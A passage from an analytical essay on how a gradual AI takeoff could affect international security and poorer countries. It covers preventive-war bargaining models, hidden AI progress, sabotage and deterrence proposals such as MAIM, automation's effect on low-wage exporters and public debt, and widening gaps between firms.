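where $n$ is the number of rounds left, including the current one, and $d$ is the fall in $p$ before the next round. The left side is what the declining state loses by waiting. The right side is the most that the rising state can add to its offer today, because a war would already give the declining state a share $p$ of today's prize on average. With five rounds left, the declining state will tolerate a fall of up to 0.075 a round. With 21 rounds left, it will tolerate only 0.015. Gradualness helps only if each step is small relative to the future at stake.

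Over the same five rounds, though, a gradual decline makes war much less tempting. For the declining state, fighting is better than peace by 1.30 if its power falls all at once, but by only 0.10 if it falls evenly. In the even decline, the temptation is greatest in the first round. If the two states somehow got through that round without a war, the rising state could offer enough to keep the peace in every later round, because fewer rounds would remain to fight over.

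The example makes war look more attractive than it usually is. Victors rarely keep everything they win, and most governments care less about gains 20 years away. A rising state can also sometimes slow its own rise by giving up something lasting, such as a military base.

### Progress that a rival cannot see

Both states in the example know exactly how fast $p$ will fall. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro dropped this assumption in *Known Unknowns* (2014). They pointed out that most large, rapid shifts in power come from a decision to arm, such as by building nuclear weapons. If a rival could see that decision, it could usually deter the project by threatening to attack. But a state that can hide the project may hope to finish it before the rival can act. The rival knows this, and may attack without good evidence that any project exists. Their main case is the American-led invasion of Iraq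 in 2003, after which inspectors found no active nuclear weapons programme.

In the five-round example, a small suspicion is enough to make the declining state attack. Suppose it expects $p$ to fall by 0.05 a round, but thinks its rival might have a hidden project that would cut $p$ to 0.3 by the next round. Peace can bring 3.55 if there is no project and 2.15 if there is one, while fighting brings 3.45. The declining state therefore attacks if it thinks the chance of a hidden project is above one in fourteen. If states regularly attacked on suspicions of that size, about thirteen in every fourteen wars would be against a rival with no hidden project.

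AI may be easier to hide than most weapons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that nobody can count AI as they would planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could look at the same evidence and each conclude that it would win a war. One of them might also overestimate its own forces because it had not discovered a cyberattack against it. The speed-up at Anthropic was clear only when METR counted unreleased models, which shows how much progress can happen out of sight even in a company that lets outside evaluators in.

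In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of essays from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about whether speed makes this worse. Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period before AGI in which states know little about each other's progress and intentions, so a faster and more open race could be more stable. Brundage thinks the main danger is speed, because competitors in a hurry neglect safety and security. If Kreps is right, an incremental takeoff would prolong the most dangerous period.

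But uncertainty can also discourage an attack. A government that doubts its rival's progress may doubt that its own power is declining and prefer to wait for better evidence. The one-in-fourteen threshold is so low only because the hidden project in the example is devastating. If the project would merely double the rate of decline to 0.1 a round, the declining state would attack only if it thought the project more likely than not to exist.

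### Germany's fear of Russia before 1914

Germany before the First World War is a good test of the theory, since several of its leaders said in private that time was on Russia's side. In his count of past power shifts, Allison treats Germany as the rising power that threatened Britain, but German leaders could also see themselves as declining relative to Russia. Russia recovered quickly after losing a war to Japan in 1905. Its industry grew fast, French loans paid for railways towards the German border, and in 1914 Russia adopted a programme to enlarge its peacetime army by roughly 40 percent by 1917.

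Decades of steady economic growth in Russia threatened to shift the military balance sharply against Germany within about three years. Germany's war plan relied on defeating France in about six weeks, before Russia could bring its full army to the border. The plan would fail once better railways let Russian troops arrive sooner.

Gottlieb von Jagow, the German foreign secretary, said that Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, told him in the spring of 1914 that Russia would finish arming in two or three years. Moltke wanted to fight while Germany could still win. In July the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, told his adviser Kurt Riezler that the future belonged to Russia, if Riezler's diary is accurate. This is close to what the theory predicts.

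The evidence has weaknesses, since Jagow wrote his account after the war and historians dispute whether Riezler later rewrote his entries for July 1914. The timing is also hard to explain by a shift in power alone. Germany did not attack in 1905, when Russia was close to helpless, and Moltke had already called for war in December 1912 without getting one. The situation changed in the summer of 1914, when a Bosnian Serb assassin killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne and Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally, wanted to punish Serbia. Bethmann Hollweg hoped that Russia would back down or, if it didn't, that Britain would stay out.

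Fear of Russian growth made German leaders more willing to take risks in a crisis that began for other reasons, but that fear alone probably did not produce a planned attack. Slowly losing ground in AI could likewise do little visible harm for years and then make a dispute over something else, such as Taiwan, much more dangerous. A gradual trend can also cross a military threshold. An AI system that steadily got better at tracking submarines might make little difference until it could find nearly all of them.

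### Who would attack over AI

A state might attack because it is falling behind in AI, or because it is ahead and expects a rival to catch up. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios and concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They thought a state would be more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both conclusions.

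The leader is the likelier attacker because its position has the furthest to fall. It would also know from experience what AGI can do, and might have new weapons that make an attack easier. A follower would have to attack a stronger country based on a forecast. In an incremental takeoff, the leader's lead will eventually shrink if other countries can copy its discoveries, and fast copying could make the leader the more dangerous party.

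Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the four variables that Burdette and Demelash use: the kind of power shift leaders expect, how well the available forms of attack would work, what the attacker would lose by using them, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The last variable is missing from the bargaining example, in which the rising state always exploits its strength. Britain let the United States overtake it partly because British leaders did not expect the Americans to use their power that way.

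An attack on an AI programme is also less certain to work than an attack on an army. Destroying a data centre doesn't destroy what researchers know, and a country can rebuild. An attack that delayed the rival by a year would be worth much less than the total victory in the example.

According to the report Clark quotes, the risk is highest if leaders expect explosive growth, decisive military advantages, rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. If AI takes a long time to spread through economies and armed forces, leaders may feel they have time to catch up. Clark sees a dilemma for government advisers, because persuading leaders that AI is extremely powerful could make them more willing to attack. When he wrote this, he worked for Anthropic, which has spent years telling governments that AI is extremely powerful.

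China might have little interest in attacking. In his essay for the Perry World House volume, Karl Mueller suggests that Beijing could let American companies make the expensive discoveries first, and then try to use them more effectively. China would then rely on espionage, because an attack would damage research it hoped to copy.

### Nuclear weapons and the rarity of preventive war

Raising the cost of war in the five-round example has no effect at first. Fighting today becomes less attractive to the declining state, but its threat to fight tomorrow becomes weaker too, and the rising state can offer it less. The declining state still prefers war until the cost reaches 2.5, half the value of all five prizes. (This depends on the rising state making all the offers. If the declining state could bargain harder, a smaller cost would be enough.)

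Nuclear weapons can easily push the cost above that level. If a nuclear exchange would cause losses worth 100 times the prize, a one-in-forty chance of the war going nuclear would be enough to keep the peace. In the same volume, Fearon argues that AGI will not change this. North Korea has about 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, in which size and strength decide the result, and a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can win the auction even if its economy is much smaller.

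To escape nuclear retaliation, a country with AGI would need either a first strike that destroyed a rival's entire nuclear force or a nearly perfect defence. The strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and buried warheads and destroy them all at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse them under real conditions. If a strike had 1,000 independent steps, each with a 99.9 percent chance of working, the chance that they all worked would be only about 37 percent. The defender could also add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks or hide weapons in new places. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb smuggled into a port.

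Fearon makes a strong case that AGI would not let one great power conquer another, but his argument is less reassuring about what states might do to protect themselves. He concedes that even a modest improvement in first-strike ability could lead a rival to take dangerous countermeasures, and that both sides might become more afraid of waiting in a crisis. Rendall and colleagues add that a weaker nuclear power might hand some launch decisions to AI. They cite the "dead hand", a Soviet system that partly automated retaliation, as a precedent. Fearon's argument also applies only to countries that have nuclear weapons or a committed ally that does.

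Preventive war was uncommon even before nuclear weapons, and several of the reasons would still apply. Leaders rarely know how long a trend will last, and they can respond to a rising rival by finding allies or investing at home. A preventive war can also bring in other countries. Germany, for example, defeated Russia in the First World War but still lost the war. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear facilities before its first test in 1964 but decided against it. The two countries later became partners against the Soviet Union.

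States can still misjudge whether to attack when every alternative looks bad, because leaders weigh what they expect from peace as well as from war. Mueller's example is Japan, which began a disastrous war with the United States in 1941 out of strategic desperation. He thinks it plausible that Chinese leaders could feel similarly desperate if they were about to decisively lose a race to AGI.

### Why sabotage is likelier

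Governments have many ways to slow a rival's AI programme without starting a war. Mueller's list includes cyberattacks, secret damage to equipment, assassination and threats against investors. The threat of retaliation does little to deter an attacker who expects to stay hidden. Some of these methods are also cheap, and an attacker with little to lose may try them even if they will probably fail. The best-known precedent is Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme and became public in 2010. The two governments that reportedly built it have never officially admitted doing so.

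In the bargaining example, successful sabotage could prevent a war. When $p$ falls by 0.1 a round, the declining state attacks because fighting is worth 3.45 and peace is worth at most 3.35. If sabotage kept $p$ at 0.7 for one more round, peace could be worth up to 3.75, more than fighting. This assumes that the rising state doesn't treat the sabotage itself as a reason for war.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between the United States and China as a game. Both countries grow fastest if they cooperate, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. As a made-up example, suppose each country gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both commit sabotage. If only one commits sabotage, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. A country that chooses sabotage therefore gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival cooperates,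 and 1 instead of 0 if its rival commits sabotage too, so both commit sabotage and get 1 each.

Root finds that repeating this game makes competition worse, although repetition often makes cooperation easier because players can punish each other later. Powerful new weapons and the option of striking first also worsen competition. Cooperation becomes possible when he adds dangers that threaten both countries, such as misuse of AI or its spread to other actors. These results depend on the payoffs Root chose, so they show how mutual sabotage could arise but not how likely it is.

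In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, which was meant to make the threat of sabotage a source of stability. As Mazarr explains it in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to disable the project. They might secretly spoil the training of a model or destroy the data centres. This expectation is supposed to deter states from making the attempt. The name recalls Mutual Assured Destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return.

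Mazarr thinks that this comparison gets the Cold War backwards. Nuclear deterrence worked because each side could retaliate after an attack, so neither had to strike first. Under MAIM, each side threatens to strike first, in response to research. He and two RAND colleagues raised several practical objections:

- Without nuclear weapons, neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory.
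- Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war.
- No clear threshold separates ordinary progress from a bid for dominance, so each side would watch the other with a suspicion close to paranoia.
- A country that got to superintelligence before its rival struck might be able to block the attack.

The missing threshold matters most in an incremental takeoff, where each model is only slightly better than the last and no single release is an obvious reason to attack. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and unevenly across fields, which he thinks will make states less tempted to use force. He also thinks neither American nor Chinese officials currently expect to fall decisively behind. He may be right about open attacks, but small acts of sabotage don't need a clear threshold. A government could interfere with a rival's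 AI programme a little every year without either side ever having to choose war.

Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end of opinion on how likely preventive conflict is, and work led by Burdette at the low end. The two groups may differ partly because they are describing different kinds of conflict. A cyberattack on a training run is far more likely than a war, though its victim might retaliate and start one.

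AI companies are poorly prepared for attack or sabotage. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* warns that AI data centres are tempting targets and are not on track to withstand the most capable state attackers. In March 2026, Iranian drones struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn’t Ready* (Balents, 2026) calls this the first deliberate physical attack on privately owned data centres. The strikes show that a country far behind in AI can damage the infrastructure of the leading country's companies. They are not evidence that states will go to war over AI, because Iran was retaliating for an American and Israeli campaign against it.

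### Making an attack pointless

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States prepare to survive the transition to AGI, whatever course it takes. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disable and develop ways to counter an opponent's AI-enabled forces as they appeared, rather than try to win the race to AGI or slow it down. This would give US leaders less reason to fear a rival's breakthrough and leave rivals with less to gain from an attack.

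Mazarr's own alternative to MAIM is similar, but adds a formal promise by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI programmes. Both proposals fit an incremental takeoff well, since governments would have years to disperse data centres, add spare capacity and improve their defences. In the bargaining example, such defences reduce how far $p$ falls when a rival makes progress.

Protection is expensive, and Mueller warns that an attacker can look for whatever weak point remains. But unlike most military preparations, spare capacity and better computer security threaten nobody. They do conflict with MAIM, which works only if each side's AI projects stay vulnerable. If China could no longer disable an American project, it would have one less reason to trust that the United States would not use that project to dominate it.

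A leading state could try to replace that vulnerability with a promise. Patell and Guest consider how the United States could commit itself not to threaten other countries' survival, even if AI gave it the power to do so. They identify two obstacles. First, a penalty for breaking the promise that looks large today may seem trivial to a country that AI has made enormously richer and stronger. Second, even rivals that trust the current government's intentions may expect them to change as it gains power, or may not trust its successors.

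In the two-round example, the rising state gains 0.45 in the second round by cutting its payment from 0.7 to 0.25. A penalty larger than 0.45 would make its promise believable. Breaking a public promise usually damages a state's reputation, but Patell and Guest doubt that this would outweigh the gains from total dominance. They also discuss measures that would make domination difficult or impossible instead of only penalising it, though some of these need technology that does not exist yet.

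Reassuring rivals is easier if they are unsure whether dominance is possible, whether the United States is close to it, or whether the United States would abuse it. The promise then only has to reduce their fear enough to make war unattractive. Rivals who expect to catch up need to trust the promise only until they do. Such uncertainty and the expectation of catching up are both more likely in a gradual takeoff than in a sudden one, because leads would be smaller and other countries would have longer to respond.

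### How AI could raise risks through smaller wars

Nuclear weapons may discourage large wars but make small ones more likely, which scholars call the stability-instability paradox. *Revisiting the Stability–Instability Paradox in AI-Enabled Warfare* quotes the British strategist B. H. Liddell Hart, who argued as early as 1954 that the hydrogen bomb reduced the chance of full-scale war but increased the possibility of limited war through "widespread local aggression".

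Most pairs of hostile neighbours have no nuclear weapons, so they lack the strongest restraint on preventive war. They may also get military AI at different times. Fearon notes that early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, a territory it had long disputed with Armenia. A regional power that got a similar advantage from AI might attack before its neighbour caught up, and a neighbour that expected this might attack first. Fearon guesses that AI will favour defenders overall, because attackers have to cross open ground where better sensors can find them. If so, a state that gets AI gradually could become harder to invade.

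Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, ask whether smaller wars could also cause catastrophes. They include civil wars, proxy wars and wars between smaller states. For wars that draw in great powers, they multiply four quantities:

$$R_{\text{wars}} \times R_{\text{involvement}} \times R_{\text{escalation}} \times (1 - R_{\text{de-escalation}})$$

The four factors are the rate of smaller wars, the share in which great powers back opposite sides, the share of those that start to escalate, and the chance that the great powers fail to stop the escalation. Kempkey and colleagues give no numbers for them. As an invented example, suppose AI raises the second and third factors by a quarter each and lowers the success rate of de-escalation from 95 to 90 percent. The risk would roughly triple, mostly because de-escalation would fail twice as often.

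AI could make de-escalation harder by shortening the time for decisions and filling a crisis with convincing false information. During the Cold War, no proxy war became a direct war between the superpowers. Kempkey and colleagues attribute this to careful management that sometimes barely succeeded and that relied on direct communication and having hours to decide. They also note that 61 armed conflicts involving at least one state were active in 2024, the most since records began in 1946, though many were too small to count as wars.

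Fighters also learn from each other's wars. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, and Ukrainian investigators have looked into reports that people linked to cartels joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly drones. The attacks had increased before those reports appeared, and so far human skill has spread rather than AI. Kempkey and colleagues still think AI will probably make catastrophic terrorism more successful as knowledge from war zones spreads. Fearon, too, worries more about small groups with biological or chemical weapons than about one great power using AGI to defeat another.

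Kempkey and colleagues did not estimate the risk of war between great powers, so we cannot compare it with the risks they studied. They also judged only whether a risk would rise, not by how much. All of their pathways require smaller states and armed groups to get capable AI. Open-weight models already make that fairly easy for anyone with the hardware, but turning a model into a working weapon takes equipment, training and people who know how to use it.

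## What an uneven rollout could do to poorer countries

An uneven rollout of AI would affect most poor countries through trade and public budgets well before it affected them through war. Some could lose income outright, rather than just grow more slowly than the rich world. Economists disagree about how likely that is, largely because the best-known forecasts leave out the mechanisms that would cause it.

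### When cheap labour loses its value

Many poor countries earn foreign currency by selling things that take a lot of inexpensive labour to make. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, show how an invention can make the world richer and such a country poorer. In their simplest model, the world economy produces

$$Y = K^{\alpha}L^{1-\alpha}$$

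$K$ is capital, which here includes people's skills, and $L$ is unskilled labour. Capital receives a share $\alpha$ of world income, $Y$, and labour receives the rest. A country that has only labour therefore earns the world wage, $(1-\alpha)Y/L$, for each worker. A labour-saving invention raises $\alpha$, and producers adopt it once the world has enough capital per worker to make it profitable.

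Suppose the world has twice that much capital per worker, and the invention raises $\alpha$ from 0.3 to 0.4. World output rises by 7 percent, but the wage falls by 8 percent, because labour's share of output shrinks faster than output grows. A country with some capital of its own also loses if it has less than about 44 percent of the world average capital per worker. The result depends on how scarce labour already is. With six times the capital needed, the same invention would raise the wage by 2.5 percent.

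A government could tax the winners in its own country to compensate the losers, but here the winners live abroad, and no institution can make them pay. Korinek and Stiglitz apply the same reasoning to exporters of oil and other raw materials, which would lose income if AI helped factories and transport use less of these materials.

The loss may not last, because high returns encourage people to build more machines, which raises the value of the workers who use them. Korinek and Stiglitz find that, under standard assumptions, workers end up better off in the long run if capital and labour are the only inputs to production. Workers may not benefit if something else is scarce, such as land, minerals or skilled people, because the gains may go to whoever supplies it. In the extreme case, where machines substitute perfectly for people, wages cannot rise above the cost of having a machine do the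 work, and all the long-run benefit goes to the owners of natural resources. AGI would come close to this case for cognitive work.

A gradual takeoff should give capital more time to build up, but it could bring a new labour-saving invention before workers have recovered from the last one.

A poor country can also miss out on growth. South Korea rejected advice to specialise in rice and moved from cheap manufactured goods to more complex ones, learning as it went. Korinek and Stiglitz think automation is closing this route, and that AI expertise will be harder to copy than earlier technology because private companies hold so much of it.

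### Call centres and software

Selling services abroad was supposed to be one replacement for factory exports. Korinek and Stiglitz suggested call centres as an example but warned that work a company can send abroad may also be easier to automate.

A few countries now depend heavily on such work. The Philippine industry association, IBPAP, counted about 1.8 million workers and $38 billion in revenue in 2024, equal to roughly 8 percent of the country's GDP. Nasscom, its Indian counterpart, put technology exports at about $224 billion in the year to March 2025, more than a quarter of everything India sold abroad. The Indian industry employed about 5.8 million people, only about 1 percent of the country's workers, so a slump would probably hurt India's foreign earnings more than its total employment.

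Both industries were still growing at that point. In India, revenue rose by about 5 percent and employment by about 2 percent. In July 2025 Tata Consultancy Services, the country's largest software exporter, announced about 12,000 job cuts, about 2 percent of its staff. Its chief executive blamed mismatched skills and denied that AI was the reason. All of this is weak evidence about the effects of the stronger models released since.

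Cheaper software could also lead clients to order more of it. If AI halves the hours a project takes, clients would have to order twice as many projects for the industry to keep all its workers. That is conceivable for software, since many firms have work they could never afford to commission, but it seems less likely for call centres, since people have little reason to phone their bank twice as often.

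### Investment, profits and public debt

AI could also draw investment towards countries that use it well. Suppose it raises productivity by 10 percent in rich countries and 5 percent in poor ones, which start with a tenth of the world's capital. If the world's capital stock stayed fixed and moved to wherever it earned most, poor countries would lose about 6 percent of theirs. Their output would still rise, but by 3 percent instead of 5.

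The evidence that AI would draw capital away from poorer countries is weaker than the logic suggests. In *The Global Impact of AI*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025) simulate the world economy and find that rich countries would on balance send slightly more money abroad. In the simulation, AI brings large productivity gains in services that countries trade little, such as health care and education. These services become cheaper in rich countries, and those countries' currencies lose some of their value. The weaker currencies help exports enough to outweigh the extra investment at home.

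Poorer countries could lose more directly if profits go to foreign AI companies. A call centre in Manila might charge a foreign client $100 for a piece of work, all of which stays in the Philippines as wages, rent and local profit. With AI, competition might push the price down to $70, with $20 of that going to the foreign company that supplies the model. The Philippines would then earn $50 from the same work. Korinek and Stiglitz expect AI to favour a few dominant firms because it is expensive to create and cheap to copy. They fear that the countries where those firms are based could become "superstar countries" that collect most of the profits.

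Tax revenue would then fall just as more people needed help, because governments usually tax wages more heavily than anything else. Taxing the foreign suppliers is difficult, since multinational companies can shift profits to low-tax countries through the prices they charge their own subsidiaries. Korinek and Stiglitz favour dividing a company's worldwide profit among countries by a formula, but they warn that a formula based only on sales could disadvantage poor countries.

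A government's interest payments don't shrink when its revenue does. If a government collects 100, pays 20 in interest and spends 80 on everything else, losing a tenth of its revenue means it has to cut that other spending by an eighth, from 80 to 70. If half the interest is in dollars and its currency also loses a fifth of its value, the cut is nearly a sixth. About half of low-income countries were already in debt distress or at high risk of it in 2025, according to the IMF and World Bank's joint assessment.

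### What the forecasts assume

Cerutti and colleagues start from earlier simulations for the United Kingdom, in which AI raised productivity by between 1.3 and 3.4 percent over ten years. They scale this gain for each region:

$$\text{gain}_i = \text{gain}_{UK} \times \frac{\text{preparedness}_i \times \text{exposure}_i}{\text{preparedness}_{UK} \times \text{exposure}_{UK}} \times \text{access}_i$$

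Exposure is the share of jobs whose tasks overlap heavily with what AI can do. Preparedness comes from the IMF's AI Preparedness Index, which scores 174 countries on digital infrastructure, skills and labour policies, innovation and economic integration, and regulation. Singapore scores 0.80, India 0.49 and Nigeria 0.34. Access equals 1 in the main scenarios, meaning every country can get the technology it wants.

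On this basis, US productivity rises by 1.5 percent over ten years in the low case and 4.3 percent in the high case. GDP rises by more because higher productivity also encourages investment.

| Region | Preparedness | GDP gain after ten years, low case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.77 | 1.8% | 5.4% |
| Other advanced economies | 0.73 | 1.6% | 4.7% |
| EU and Switzerland | 0.68 | 1.5% | 4.4% |
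| China | 0.64 | 1.2% | 3.5% |
| Emerging Latin America, Middle East and Africa | 0.50 | 1.1% | 3.2% |
| Emerging Asia, Central Asia and Russia | 0.50 | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| Low-income countries | 0.35 | 0.9% | 2.7% |

Preparedness seems to matter more than exposure for the poorest countries. When each sector is weighted by its share of output, lower exposure alone would leave them with about 59 percent of the American productivity gain, and lower preparedness alone with about 45 percent. Together the two leave them with about 27 percent. The GDP gains in the table differ less, presumably because poor countries also benefit from trading with richer ones.

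Cerutti and colleagues also modelled export controls and hardware shortages by halving the productivity gains of low-income countries and of emerging economies other than China. Those countries then lost about 1 percentage point of GDP on average, and the American gain was more than three times that of the low-income group. Raising each poorer country's preparedness to that of the best-prepared country in its group narrowed the gap but did not close it.

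Economists at the World Trade Organization (WTO) expect larger effects. According to the WTO's *World Trade Report 2025* (2025), AI could raise incomes by 14 percent in high-income economies by 2040, but by only 8 percent in lower-income economies if they don't catch up in digital technology. If they partly catch up, their gain could reach 15 percent.

*Harnessing AI for inclusive growth* (Bacchetta, Bekkers and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difference between these outcomes to infrastructure, policy and productivity. In a middle scenario, governments close half the gap in AI-related infrastructure and policy, which gives low-income economies a gain of 11 percent (Shipena, *AI trade gains could lift low-and middle-income economies*). The last four points depend on poorer countries also becoming much more productive at the tasks in which they use AI.

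In the two more hopeful scenarios, Bacchetta and colleagues also give a larger role to "basic AI", which helps people with low and medium skills. In the pessimistic one, advanced AI mostly benefits highly skilled workers, who are concentrated in rich countries. The larger role for basic AI lowers the gain in high-income economies to 12.2 percent in the middle scenario. A poor country can build power lines and train teachers, but it has little influence over which kind of AI the leading laboratories develop. Even the infrastructure is a long way off, since only about one person in five in low-income economies has internet access.

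The forecast gaps are modest by historical standards. In the IMF's high case, the income ratio between the United States and low-income countries widens by about 0.3 percent a year, and the WTO's pessimistic scenario implies about 0.4 percent a year between high- and low-income economies. During the great divergence between the West and the rest of the world, the ratio widened by about 0.6 percent a year. A poor country already growing faster than the rich ones might keep catching up, but more slowly.

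But these forecasts are not about AGI. If AI kept the same two-to-one split but added 10 percentage points a year to growth in America and 5 in low-income countries, the ratio of American incomes to those in low-income countries would double in about 15 years.

The IMF simulation also leaves out much of what Korinek and Stiglitz worry about. It treats AI as a productivity gain in every country and does not model the replacement of workers. Nobody becomes unemployed, foreigners own no firms, and governments keep their debts under control in the long run, so it is unsurprising that every region gains. The simulation gives a useful estimate of how unevenly the benefits could spread if those dangers did not materialise, but it cannot be used to judge whether they will.

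### Skipping stages

Poor countries sometimes gain from not having an older technology. Kenya's M-Pesa, which lets people send and save money by mobile phone, spread quickly because so many Kenyans lived far from a bank branch. Cerutti and colleagues note that it also led to better mobile networks and helped new technology firms start. They also find DeepSeek's cheap open-weight model somewhat encouraging, because it suggested that countries with few advanced chips need not fall far behind.

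AI could do something similar where trained people are scarce. A village without a doctor or an agronomist may benefit a lot from even an imperfect adviser on a phone. Korinek and Stiglitz point to software that uses local soil and weather data to recommend planting times, and to online markets that reduce the power of the middlemen who buy farmers' crops. But acting on business or medical advice takes judgement, whereas sending money with M-Pesa takes only a few keystrokes.

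The best evidence that AI helps the less skilled most comes from call centres. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied about 5,200 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, as their company introduced an AI tool that suggested replies. With the tool, agents resolved 15 percent more problems an hour on average. Less skilled and less experienced agents improved by about 30 percent, while the best agents barely got faster and the quality of their work fell slightly. The tool had learned from past conversations which replies worked, so it could pass on the habits of good agents to weaker ones.

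A tool that helps each agent can still reduce the number of agents a company needs. If each agent does 15 percent more work an hour, 87 agents can do what 100 did before. The gain goes to the Philippines only if clients buy more of the service or pay higher wages.

Small businesses in Kenya had a very different experience. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a five-month trial in which 640 entrepreneurs were randomly given either an AI business adviser, which used OpenAI's GPT-4 to answer questions over WhatsApp, or a standard business guide. On average, the adviser made no difference to revenue and profit. But entrepreneurs whose businesses had been doing well before the trial did about 15 percent better with it, and those who had been struggling did about 8 percent worse.

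Both groups used the adviser, but an exploratory look at their messages suggested that the struggling entrepreneurs asked about harder problems. A support agent can see within minutes whether a suggested reply has worked, while a shopkeeper may spend scarce money following advice and learn months later that it was wrong.

In Nigeria the results were better. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) tested a six-week after-school programme in which secondary pupils practised English with a chatbot while teachers guided them. Their English scores rose by 0.23 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil to about the 59th percentile. Pupils at all levels improved, though the stronger ones gained more. Since the comparison group had no such programme, some of the benefit may have come from the extra teaching.

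So AI can help people in poor countries a good deal, and teachers or well-designed tools seem to affect whether the weakest benefit. This fits the IMF's emphasis on preparedness. It also suggests that cheap models alone would not close the gap, because poor countries most lack the people and institutions that make AI safe to rely on. Newer models might give the struggling Kenyan entrepreneurs better advice than GPT-4 did, but they would also give better advice to the successful ones.

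### A more unequal world or an unstable one

Wider income gaps need not destabilise the international order. The gap between rich and poor countries has been enormous since 1945, and the main institutions of trade and finance have survived it. The poorest countries are also a small part of the world economy. The eight in the IMF simulation's low-income group, which include Nigeria and Bangladesh, together produce 1.5 percent of world output. If several of them defaulted at once, their people would suffer badly, but the effect on the world's banks would be small.

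Larger debtors can endanger their lenders. When Mexico announced in 1982 that it could not pay its debts, the nine biggest American banks had lent developing countries nearly three times their own capital. Emergency loans and years of renegotiation saved the banks, while Latin America went through a decade of stagnation. Emerging economies other than China now produce about 16 percent of world output. AI could hurt many of them at once, since it would cut the price of the same exports everywhere. They also owe money to a wider mix of lenders, which slows settlements. Zambia defaulted in 2020 and did not reach a deal with its bondholders until 2024.

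Still, if export income falls gradually, lenders and governments have years to see the problem coming. A crisis like the one in 1982 would probably also need a sudden shock, such as a jump in interest rates or a model that replaced most call-centre work within a year or two.

The effect on migration is hard to predict. Clemens (2020) finds in *The Emigration Life Cycle* that emigration tends to rise as poor countries get richer, until income reaches roughly $10,000 per person, adjusted for local prices, and then starts to fall. Many of the poorest people cannot afford to leave, so if AI kept a very poor country poor, fewer of its people might emigrate than if it had grown richer. Laid-off programmers and call-centre workers in India or the Philippines are better placed to go because they have savings, education and English, but AI could also be reducing demand for their skills in the countries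 they would move to.

Poorer governments might instead turn against the international economic system. Korinek and Stiglitz expect a strong backlash if people in developing countries come to see globalisation as a way of extracting money from them, and argue that rich countries should share the gains out of self-interest. Poor countries have tried to change the system together before. In 1974 they got the United Nations General Assembly to adopt a declaration calling for a "New International Economic Order", with better terms of trade and more control over foreign companies, but very little came of it. Oil exporters, by contrast, had just been able to quadruple the price of oil because rich countries could not do without it.

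That precedent suggests that resentment changes little unless the poorer side controls something the richer side needs. A few countries might, since AI hardware depends on critical minerals. Most would have less leverage than before if AI reduced the need for their labour and raw materials, and they would rely on foreign companies for AI models.

Those countries are more likely to become subordinate to others than to face upheaval. The great divergence of the nineteenth century coincided with European rule over most of Africa and much of Asia, partly because industrial countries could build weapons and railways that others could not. Conquest on that scale is very unlikely today, but a government that cannot pay its debts may have to accept a creditor's terms on military bases, mining rights or votes in international bodies. If dozens of governments were stuck in that position, the global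 order would have changed for the worse without a war or a financial crash.

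## How gaps between firms and workers could weaken states from within

AI could also unsettle the countries that gain most from it. Its benefits reach some firms, occupations and towns years before others, and people who lose out can vote, strike or riot. If they push a powerful government to abandon trade agreements or neglect its allies, other countries suffer too. Economists have measured the effects of an earlier shock, the growth of Chinese exports to the United States, which followed most of this sequence.

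### Leading firms and the rest

The gap between the best firms and the rest was widening long before companies had generative AI. Andrews, Criscuolo and Gal compared firms in 24 countries in *The Best versus the Rest* (2016), a paper for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. They defined the global frontier as the most productive 5 percent of firms in each industry. From 2001 to 2013, output per worker grew by 2.8 percent a year at frontier manufacturers and by 0.6 percent at the others. In services, the rates were 3.6 and 0.4 percent. Over twelve years, those rates widen the gap by about 30 percent in manufacturing and 46 percent in services.

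Firms enter and leave the frontier every year, so these figures compare groups, not individual companies. A firm that can charge high prices also looks more productive than it is. But the gap widened most in industries where governments had done least to encourage competition, which suggests that some firms stayed behind because they faced little pressure to catch up. AI could widen the gap further, since it helps firms most when they already have good data and staff who can check its work.

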